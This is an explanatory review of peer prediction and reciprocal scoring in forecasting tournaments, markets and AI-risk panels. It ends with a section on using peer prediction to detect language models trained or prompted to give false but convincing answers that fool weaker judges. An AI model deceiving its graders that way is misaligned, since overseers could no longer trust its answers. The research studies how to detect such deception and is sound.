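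| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the central forecast, reciprocal scoring did as well as paying for accuracy, and both did clearly better than the lottery. On all five numbers together, the Brier group did significantly better than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03).

That second result may be weak evidence about accuracy. The measure adds up the squared distances between each of the five numbers and the outcome, so a forecaster would get the best expected score by writing the same number five times. This favours narrow ranges, and the Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two. The Brier group's instructions had included an example in which the narrower of two ranges scored better.

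A more serious limitation is that participants were trying to match experts, not one another, and the instructions told them that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The superforecasters competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. Lehmann argues that this is closer to proxy scoring, in which a good estimate stands in for the truth, than to two equal groups predicting each other. The trial shows that ordinary people work about as hard to match a panel of experts as to match actual outcomes, but it doesn't show what the experts would do if their pay depended only on each other's forecasts.

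Lehmann reports mixed results from two other trials of similar payments. In one, Atanasov and colleagues scored people against a combination of other people's forecasts. This improved their estimates of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did. In the other, people predicted the box-office revenues of Australian films and earned more for being near the median prediction. They did better than random guessing, but they were much more accurate on a different set of questions that paid for matching the true outcome, though those questions may have been easier.

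### Thirteen pandemic policies

Karger and colleagues also tried reciprocal scoring on the kind of question it was meant for. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of eleven policies or either of two bundles of policies. This time each team really was predicting the other's forecasts. The forecasters had two weeks, and after the first four days they could see their teammates' forecasts and messages.

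The table gives the median estimate of how many deaths each policy would prevent in 2020.

| Policy | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| Mask mandate, free masks and stay-at-home order together | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 |
| School closures, vaccine prize and contact tracing together | 20,000 |
| Making and mailing out free masks | 16,500 |
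| Closing schools | 15,000 |
| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 |
| Closing indoor dining | 10,250 |
| Closing universities | 10,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

The forecasters thought the first bundle would prevent fewer than 64,750 deaths, the sum of their separate estimates for its three parts. This is plausible, since masks help less when people stay at home.

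The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Karger and colleagues take this as evidence that the method gives stable results. But the teams were paid to agree and had access to the same news and published models, so they might have agreed just as closely even if their rankings were wrong.

Nobody can check the policy estimates directly, so Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research. A study of 114 European regions, on which Monrad also worked, found that bans on gatherings of more than 30 people were among the least effective measures, and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. Both findings fit the ranking. Two other studies found only weak evidence for contact tracing, which the forecasters had placed near the bottom. But several studies also found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders,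 which the forecasters considered the most effective single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order they described was stricter than most real ones. Such differences in definition make the comparison a weak test, because they can explain a disagreement and may also produce an agreement by chance.

The forecasts without any new policy are easier to judge. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the forecasters predicted 110,000 deaths and gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The ranking of policies could still be right, because an error that shifts every forecast by the same amount doesn't change their order.

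In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, which they estimated differed from their beliefs by only 15% on average. Seven forecasters said one reason was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they knew something it didn't. These are two of the problems that careful recruitment and large teams were supposed to solve.

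### When everyone reads the same news

Reciprocal scoring can hide private evidence, as the reviewer example shows. Suppose an editor asks two large groups of reviewers how likely a claim is to be true, and pays each reviewer for being close to the other group's median. If everyone is honest, convinced reviewers say 60% and unconvinced ones say 20%. Whether or not the claim is true, most reviewers are convinced, so the median is always 60%. Unconvinced reviewers therefore earn the most by also answering 60%, and the editor receives the same forecast for every claim.

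Sharing evidence within each group would solve the problem in this case. If members compared impressions first, each group would see whether the share of convinced reviewers was nearer 60% or 90%. Each group would then know whether the claim was true and could expect the other to know too.

Karger and colleagues also give a general mathematical argument that forecasters will be honest. In their model, a forecaster cares about two things, being close to the truth and being close to the other forecasters, so she submits

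(1 − r) × her best estimate of the truth + r × the average forecast she expects from the others

Here r is the weight she puts on matching other people. It is zero if there is no prize and approaches one as the prize becomes large compared with her concern for the truth.

In this model, each forecaster starts with no information and then receives one private signal that is correct on average. Because she has no other information, her signal is her best estimate of both the truth and the other forecasters' average. The two parts of the formula are therefore equal, and she reports her signal whatever the value of r. A larger prize does no harm and encourages her to research the question more carefully.

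This result depends on the forecasters having no information in common, but real forecasters read the same newspapers and published models. *Web Appendix for “Social Value of Public Information”* (Morris and Shin, 2002) uses the same formula for people who also see a public signal. Such models are called beauty contests, after John Maynard Keynes's example of a newspaper competition won by those who pick the faces that most other entrants find prettiest.

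Suppose that everyone sees a public figure y, and that it is exactly as precise as each forecaster's private signal x. A forecaster's best estimate of the truth is the average of the two, (x + y)/2. If the others put a weight w on their private signals and the rest on y, she expects their average forecast to be

w × (x + y)/2 + (1 − w) × y

Substituting this into the first formula gives her own private signal a weight of (1 − r)/2 + rw/2. In equilibrium everyone uses the same weight, so this must equal w, which gives

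w = (1 − r)/(2 − r)

Suppose a published model predicts 200,000 deaths, the true number will be 300,000, and the forecasters' private evidence averages 300,000. The table shows what a large panel would report. The last column shows how much a forecaster gains from slightly better private evidence, as a percentage of what she would gain with no prize.

| Weight on matching others (r) | Weight on private evidence | Panel's average forecast | Gain from better private evidence |
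|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 250,000 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 233,000 | 89% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 209,000 | 33% |
| 1 | 0 | 200,000 | 0% |

Even without a prize, the panel gives too much weight to the published model, a problem that Palley and Soll's pivoting tries to correct. Reciprocal scoring makes this worse, because a forecaster who cares only about the prize ignores what she has found out herself and repeats the published number.

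The last column shows that, under these assumptions, a larger prize makes private research less worthwhile, contrary to the claim that larger prizes lead to better research. As r rises, the other forecasts depend more on the published model, which everyone has already read, so private research is less useful for predicting them.

Teams reduce the problem but don't remove it. If twelve members pool independent private evidence, they should give that evidence a weight of 92% in an honest forecast. With an r of 0.9 they would give it 55%, much better than the 9% that people working alone would give their own evidence. With an r of 1 the weight is still zero.

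Nobody has measured r in real forecasters. The survey suggests that it is well below one for many of them, since most said they had simply reported their beliefs. That is reassuring, but it also means that their honesty came partly from motives other than the prize. The model would predict the low forecasts of deaths if forecasters relied too much on published projections, but an honest panel that underestimated the epidemic would have produced the same forecasts.

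### Markets that close at random

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a prediction market that does not need a verifiable outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. It then uses the last forecast in place of the true outcome.

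If a trader changes the market's forecast from p to q and the final forecast is z, she earns

z × ln(q/p) + (1 − z) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the forecast's logarithmic score, averaged over the two possible outcomes using the final trader's probabilities, minus the same average for the previous forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues call it a cross-entropy rule. In the reviewer example, a market might open at 50%, and the first reviewer, who is convinced, would move it to 60%. She earns 0.14 if the market closes at 90% and loses 0.18 if it closes at 10%.

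The final trader has to be well informed, because scoring people against just one colleague gives them a reason to lie. If the colleague can't see the first reviewer's forecast, the reviewer scores best by moving that forecast towards the common prior. A convinced reviewer believes 60% but expects a colleague's forecast to average only 51%, while an unconvinced reviewer believes 20% but expects 46%.

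If the colleague can see her forecast, she can mislead him. Suppose the convinced reviewer pretends to be unconvinced and says 20%. Her colleague believes her, so his own forecast will probably be low as well. If the market then closes, she can expect to earn 0.16, compared with 0.02 if she is honest. Lying earns more because two confident forecasts that roughly agree score better than two uncertain forecasts that match exactly.

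Srinivasan and colleagues solve both problems by putting many other traders between a trader and the one who determines her pay. Each of them adds independent evidence, so the final forecast gets closer to the truth and her report affects it less. The last k traders get a flat fee instead. The researchers prove that honest forecasts are an equilibrium when k is large enough.

In the reviewer example, the formula gives a k of 68. It is designed to be safe in every case, though here the first reviewer would already do better to be honest with only five reviewers after her. An editor who followed the formula and wanted to score about 100 reviewers would need around 168 on average for one claim.

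The proof makes five assumptions:

- Traders reason perfectly, care only about their average payment, and know this about each other.
- They share a common prior.
- Different signals lead to different beliefs about the answer, so later traders can work out what each earlier trader saw.
- Given the truth, one trader's signal says nothing about another's.
- Every trader knows at least a little, and no single signal settles the question.

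Srinivasan and colleagues point out that all but the last are standard assumptions about ordinary prediction markets. But an ordinary market pays according to what happens, so even when traders' signals aren't independent, a trader who spots a shared mistake can profit from it. In a self-resolving market, she profits only if later traders notice it too.

Uninformative equilibria also remain, but if every trader repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast and everyone after the first earns nothing. The choice of reference trader also matters, because if the market scores each trader against someone a fixed, even number of places later, traders could in theory earn infinite rewards by alternating between 0% and 100%. Scoring everyone against the same final trader avoids this.

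Any trader might be the last, including one who wants a particular answer to win. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts, or ending the market with k trusted traders. Like the superforecasters in the trial on June 2021, trusted traders would give everyone else a reason to expect an honest answer at the end.

### Do such markets work?

Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments but report none. Others have tested simpler versions. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* found that self-resolving markets, which pay according to a feature of the market itself, were about as accurate as otherwise identical ordinary markets. As Lehmann describes the experiment, participants used play money to bet on the share of black balls in an urn, and each privately saw some balls drawn from it. The self-resolving markets closed at a random time and paid the closing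 price.

Lehmann doubts that this result would carry over to real questions. Very few participants passed a test on the rules, so they may have traded as if the market would pay according to the urn. He also thinks that such a market is a bubble, in which the asset has no value apart from what the next trader will pay. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that traders with no obvious strategy may settle on honesty simply because people tend to prefer it.

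In a smaller experiment by Slamka and colleagues, with 78 participants, three kinds of self-resolving market did slightly worse than an ordinary one. But none of the three did better than chance on yes-or-no questions, so Lehmann doubts that the participants had any useful knowledge for payments to elicit.

Organisers once settled a real prediction market this way by accident. Psychologists had bet on whether published findings would hold up in a large replication project, but the replications took so long that the organisers paid out at the final prices. Lehmann reports that nobody objected, and that the prices had correctly predicted 75% of the results. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the replication results, so we can't tell from this case how they would have bet if they had known they would be paid at the final prices.

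A newer proposal, *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), avoids using anyone's forecast as the truth. Traders can submit evidence as well as forecasts. In the paper's main example, traders bet on which of several language models is best at some task, and the evidence is test questions with known answers. When enough questions have arrived, the market chooses the winner by a lottery that favours the models with the most correct answers. With one possible setting, a model that gets 60% right has an 88% chance of beating one that gets 40% right.

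Because each question has only a small effect on the lottery, a trader gains little by holding back questions that hurt the model she has bet on. A language model checks the submissions, and traders can challenge its decisions by putting up money. Hossain and colleagues rejected peer prediction for checking submissions because the checkers might also have bet on the result. Their proof assumes that traders already have their evidence, so it doesn't cover a trader who bets on one model and then looks for questions that the other gets wrong.

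## Expert and machine panels that forecast AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied reciprocal scoring to questions that nobody can check for decades, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held it from June to October 2022. Earlier that year, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

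The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Hadshar's post on the AI results, written with the Institute, gives the split as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But its tables include forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the two figures are probably swapped.

The experts and superforecasters differed in more than expertise. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

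### Separating opinions from predictions

For questions about the next few years, the Institute set money aside to pay participants under a proper scoring rule once the outcomes were known. Karger describes the arrangement for later dates in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). Each participant gave her own forecast, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and could earn money only for those two predictions.

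In the pandemic trial, by contrast, a forecaster gave one number as both her own opinion and her prediction of the other team's forecast. Separating the two lets a dissenter report a 12% risk and still win a prize for predicting that superforecasters will say 2%. But nobody had a financial reason to be accurate in their own long-run forecasts, which are the ones the Institute mainly reports. Hadshar lists incentives among the tournament's advantages over ordinary surveys, but for these forecasts the advantage is indirect at best. Participants could also win prizes for explanations that their teammates found useful.

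Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts with people from their own group, joined mixed teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally looked at what other teams had said. Few changed their minds. At the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

### People who predicted their peers well

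Participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts (those with higher intersubjective accuracy) gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. The table shows Hadshar's figures for AI, which are each group's median estimate of the risk by 2100. "Top fifth" means the people with the best reciprocal scores.

| Group | Number of people | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive |
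|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | About 30 | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts in the top fifth | 5 | 3% | 0.24% |

Hadshar cautiously argues that these figures are a reason to worry less about AI, if predicting people well is a sign of predicting the world well. But Hadshar also gives a reason for doubt, which is that superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other.

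Projection could also produce the pattern. Suppose seven participants put a risk at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, and each expects the median estimate to match her own. The median is 1%. The three lowest predictions miss it by less than one percentage point, while the three highest miss it by 2, 9 and 29 points. Participants with low estimates would then have higher intersubjective accuracy than those with high estimates, even if nobody knew anything about the risk. The effect would be weaker if the scores depended on ratios instead of percentage points.

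Some evidence suggests that participants projected their own views onto others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. These people also made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that supports their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them.

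The worried participants misjudged what their colleagues thought of AI, even after four months of discussion. This counts somewhat against them, since they may have paid too little attention to opposing arguments, but they could still be right about AI.

Intersubjective accuracy also doesn't protect against errors caused by a question's wording. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, asking for extinction risk as odds instead of a percentage lowered the estimates by about six orders of magnitude. A participant who knew about this effect could have predicted others' answers very well without learning anything about the risk.

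### When some of the answers arrived

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...* summarises how the participants did. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
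|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each outcome and multiplying the four results gives about 65, so the evidence would favour the experts by 65 to 1 if the outcomes were independent. They probably weren't, because faster progress in language models would raise all four scores. If the four outcomes count as one surprise, the ratio is closer to three to one.

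Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, but they did worse there. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts may simply expect more change in their own fields than superforecasters do, which helps only when change is fast. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a formula that extended the current trend.

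Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk. Karger had expected something like this in the 2024 interview, because the participants who were most and least worried about AI had made similar short-run forecasts, so the outcomes couldn't show which group was right. A later project brought together 22 people, some of whom gave AI about a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and others about 0.1%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. They expected even the best question to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

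For peer prediction, the most useful test would be whether people with high intersubjective accuracy also did better on the 38 resolved questions. The Institute's summary gives no such comparison. The lack of correlation between accuracy and risk estimates doesn't answer the question either. Suppose intersubjective accuracy has a correlation of a with low risk estimates and b with accuracy about the world. If low risk estimates and accuracy about the world are uncorrelated, the only mathematical constraint is

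a² + b² ≤ 1

If a is 0.5, b can be anything from −0.87 to 0.87. Forecasters who are good at predicting people could therefore be much better or much worse than average at predicting the world.

Hadshar mentions evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but says it is unclear whether this extends to long-range ones. Trusting only the top fifth of AI experts, which is five people, would lower the group's estimate of extinction risk from 3% to 0.24%.

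### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its fourth wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The questions described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* are all expectation questions, about topics such as hiring at technology companies and data centre capacity, and none requires panellists to predict one another's answers.

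The expert panel forecast the best score any AI system would reach on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The set is small, and a reader of the article noted that this score meant solving five of 15 problems. Even so, the panel had expected the same progress to take five years.

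Asking panellists to predict each other's answers would have taken little time, but it is unlikely to have prevented this mistake, because neither minimal nor neutral pivoting can correct for a large enough surprise to everyone. Minimal pivoting, which doubles the forecast and then subtracts the prediction, could not have raised 14% above 28%, even if everyone had predicted that the others would say zero. Neutral pivoting, which doubles the correction, would have reached 33% only if panellists had expected the others to say 4.5%, less than a third of their own figure.

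Asking what others expect is more promising when a few panellists know something that the rest don't. Suppose 100 people forecast next year's best score on a benchmark. Seventy extend the published trend. Twenty have seen unpublished results and know that most of the panel has not. The other ten are enthusiasts who assume that others share their enthusiasm.

| Group | Number of people | Own forecast | Predicted median | Predicted average |
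|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend followers | 70 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Insiders | 20 | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| Enthusiasts | 10 | 50% | 45% | 45% |

The panel's median forecast and the median prediction of that forecast are both 20%, so pivoting on medians changes nothing. Averages preserve some of what the insiders know. The average forecast is 29% and the average prediction of it is 23.5%, so minimal pivoting gives 34.5%.

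The predicted-median question is still useful here for telling the insiders from the enthusiasts. Both groups give the same forecast, but only the insiders know that they disagree with the panel. Selecting for intersubjective accuracy alone would not find the insiders, because the 70 trend followers predict the median just as well. The organiser would have to look for people who predict the median correctly but give a very different forecast themselves. Even this would not separate an insider from a contrarian who knows that nobody agrees with her.

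Many of the panel's questions resolve within a year or two, so the Institute could test whether such people's forecasts deserve extra weight. It could rank panellists by how well they predicted the panel's median in early waves, then compare their accuracy on later questions. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast beat a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, so anyone who stays near the median will tend to look accurate. A fair test would therefore compare people whose own forecasts were equally far from the median.

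*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It cites an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. By the second year, the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Separate records would show which groups learn from their mistakes, but this evidence would accumulate slowly because one unexpectedly fast year for AI can make a whole set of forecasts wrong at once.

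### Forecasters that are themselves AI

An organiser can now also assemble a panel of AI systems, which can answer far more questions than people have time for. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that scores AI systems on a regularly updated set of forecasting questions and compares them with people. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

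The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems had reached the level of superforecasters on this benchmark by July 2026. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which more often require judgment about unusual events. The superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the Institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer ones. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

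Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives people and AI systems the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though people took the top four individual places. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

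All these tests use questions whose answers arrive fairly soon. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says the task now is to learn how performance declines on other kinds of question, such as questions about how one event would change the chances of another. When AI systems forecast AI risk in 2100, their good record comes from different questions, as it did for the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

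### Choosing which forecasts to trust

Combining several AI forecasts can improve accuracy. Cassi's system collects recent information, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to analyse their reasoning and produce a final answer. A larger team is not always better, however. In the Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question, while a team of the best ten trailed by 0.26. If the weaker bots' errors had been independent, most would have cancelled out in a team that large, so many of the bots were probably wrong in the same direction, perhaps because they had missed the same news.

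Picking the best ten requires a record of results. In 2019 Wang, Liu and Chen proposed using peer prediction to choose good forecasters without one. They scored people with methods such as Liu and Chen's surrogate scoring and relied more on those with the best scores. On 14 sets of human forecasts, their combined forecasts were more accurate than those from standard methods that also had no record of past accuracy.

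The method works if accurate forecasters agree with one another more than inaccurate ones do. This assumption is reasonable when people make unrelated mistakes, because inaccurate forecasters then tend to be wrong in different ways, but it is much less reasonable for AI systems.

### Why models agree

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can pick up the same mistakes. Two forecasting systems may also use the same underlying model or find the same news articles when they search. When such systems agree, the organiser is partly counting the same evidence several times.

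Suppose ten forecasters independently answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand, and each forecaster has a 70% chance of being right. If all ten say yes, the odds in favour of yes are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If the ten are instead language models that all learned their answer from one article, and the article has a 70% chance of being right, the same ten votes give odds of only 7 to 3.

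Weighting by peer scores can make this worse. Suppose ten models estimate the chance that AI will reach some milestone next year. Seven rely on the same outdated article and give 20%. The other three each found separate, newer evidence, and give 60%, 65% and 70%. The plain average is 33.5%. If the organiser scores each model by how close its estimate is to the median of the other nine, the seven that used the article get perfect scores. Giving them more weight moves the combined forecast towards 20%, away from the independent evidence.

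Comparing the models across many questions does not solve the problem. Models with the same training data agree more often on the same question than on different ones, because the text they share differs by question. The multi-question rules would therefore reward them for this agreement, as they reward reviewers who judge papers by their polish. Shared training data is also a problem for surrogate scoring, because its correction assumes that forecasters' errors are unrelated once the truth is known.

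Shared errors limit how much averaging can improve the forecasts of a panel of models. If the models are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten of them reduces the error variance to 55% of a single model's. An eleventh model reduces it only to 54.5%, and no number of models can bring it below 50%. If the eleventh member is instead a person who is no more accurate than a single model but whose errors are unrelated to the models', giving her forecast a weight of about 35% reduces the variance to 35.5%. Much of that advantage disappears if she consults one of the models before she answers, because her errors are then likely to resemble theirs.

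An organiser can estimate the correlation between models' errors from questions whose answers are known, and then give less weight to models that tend to make the same mistakes. But the estimate may not carry over to a new subject. Models that draw on different data about share prices may all draw on the same few published estimates of extinction risk from AI, including those from the 2022 tournament.

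## Scoring language models by how well their answers predict each other

When nobody has time to check a language model's answers, developers often have another model grade them. This method, called LLM-as-a-judge, works poorly when the judge is weaker than the model it grades, because the stronger model can write false answers that the judge rates highly. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a form of peer prediction instead. The weaker model only predicts what another model will write, rather than deciding whether an answer is good.

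### How the score works

Several models, called participants, answer the same question. One of them is the source and another is the target. A separate model, the expert, assigns a probability to the target's exact answer, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. The source earns

log Pr(target's answer, given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer easier for the expert to predict, and negative if it made it harder. Each participant serves as the source with every target and expert, and its total is the sum of its scores in that role.

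A language model can supply these probabilities because it generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece. In the experiments, the expert's prompt contained three earlier questions with answers from two "students", Alice and Bob, followed by the new question and Alice's answer. The program then calculated how likely the expert was to write Bob's exact answer, and repeated the calculation with Alice left out for comparison.

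In the reviewer example, a perfect expert would expect a colleague to approve 75% of the time, or 66% after seeing a rejection. An unconvinced reviewer who rejects the claim scores ln(0.34/0.25) = 0.31 if the colleague also rejects it, and ln(0.66/0.75) = −0.13 otherwise. She averages 0.02, compared with −0.02 if she approves. These are the incentives of ordinary peer prediction, except that the expert supplies the forecasts and the score subtracts a baseline. Because of the baseline, sources gain nothing if they all approve everything, since the expert would already be certain of the answer and every source would score zero.

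On average, the score equals Shannon's mutual information. A single question is enough because the expert provides the probabilities, but the score is only as accurate as those probabilities.

Qiu and colleagues also use the scores for training. For each question, they pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and adjust a model to prefer the first.

### What the theorems guarantee

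The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts have a common prior about how everyone's answers are related. The person running the scheme doesn't need to know this prior. Honest answers and honest probabilities are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score.

However, participants can score just as high in other equilibria. If every participant reversed all its yes-or-no answers and the experts knew this, the answers would be as predictable as before. "Honest" also means only that a participant reports the answer it believes, so a model that repeats a falsehood it learned from its training data still counts as honest. The same applies to *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), which rewards a group of language models with Kong's determinant measure and proves that honesty is their best strategy.

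The second theorem lets participants and experts have different priors, as long as the priors come from the same population and don't differ too much. With enough participants and experts, nobody can gain much by lying. For example, suppose there are four possible answers, no two priors differ by more than a factor of two on any answer, and seeing one answer never more than doubles or halves the probability of another. To be 95% sure that a lie gains at most 0.1 per comparison, the theorem requires at least 1,000 participants and 1,000 experts. The experiments typically used a handful of participants and often a single expert, so the theorem does little to explain their results.

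### Undoing training in deception

Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions with known answers in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. They used the known answers only to measure accuracy afterwards. They first lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama-3.1-8B.

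This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on grades from either the same small model or a judge with 7 billion parameters.

The conditions were favourable, since the answers came from four copies of Llama and only one had instructions to deceive. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that nobody had trained to deceive. Peer prediction helped bring out correct answers that a model could already give, but there is no sign that it made an honest model more accurate.

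### Telling honest models from deceptive ones

Qiu and colleagues next told some copies of the same model to be informative and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts and judges had between 135 million and 7 billion. Direct judging did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it generally improved as the size gap widened.

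Their explanation is that a strong expert can work out the answer for itself, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest answer helps more and a deceptive one does more damage.

In another test, one honest and one deceptive copy of a model answered each question. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the honest copy scored higher. Chance would give 50%. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, and SmolLM-360M has 360 million.

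| Expert | Qwen2.5-7B answering | Qwen2.5-3B answering | Mistral-7B answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5 | 80.4 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3 | 76.2 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9 | 75.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3 | 54.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1 | 74.6 | 76.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3 | 65.3 | 53.1 |

The small experts did well, but a model's size doesn't reliably predict how well it will work as an expert. With Qwen2.5-3B as the expert, the deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B usually scored higher than the honest one. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing possible experts on questions with known answers. This assumes that an expert that does well on those questions will also do well on questions nobody can check.

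The theorems can't explain the success in this table. If A and B are the two answers, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(B given A) ÷ Pr(B) = Pr(A given B) ÷ Pr(A)

If each answer is scored only against the other, a perfect expert would therefore give both answers the same score on every question, so any difference comes from the expert's errors. In most pairings those errors favoured the honest copy, but this may not hold for other models, and a model trained to exploit the errors might reverse the advantage.

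Most of the deceptive models lied on every question because they were instructed to or were trained on examples of lying. The exception was MisleadLM, which learned to mislead from ordinary training on human feedback, and its results were similar. Neither kind resembles a model that is usually honest and lies only when it has something to gain. The models were also small by the standards of late 2026. One had 405 billion parameters, but it was used only in a test of whether larger models score higher, which they generally did.

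Scoring two 8-billion-parameter models on all 37,000 questions, with a 7-billion-parameter expert, takes 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly two to eight seconds per question. Having a judge of the same size grade one model takes 10 to 30 hours. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants, so six participants need nine times as many as two.

### Honest answers and correct answers

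Qiu and colleagues also tested whether individual answers with higher scores were more likely to be correct. The table gives the correlation between score and correctness, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
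| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction worked better than direct judging with the smallest models but worse with the larger ones. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer prediction scores than correct ones. The participants had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, so someone who already had a 7-billion-parameter judge would have done better to have it grade the answers directly.

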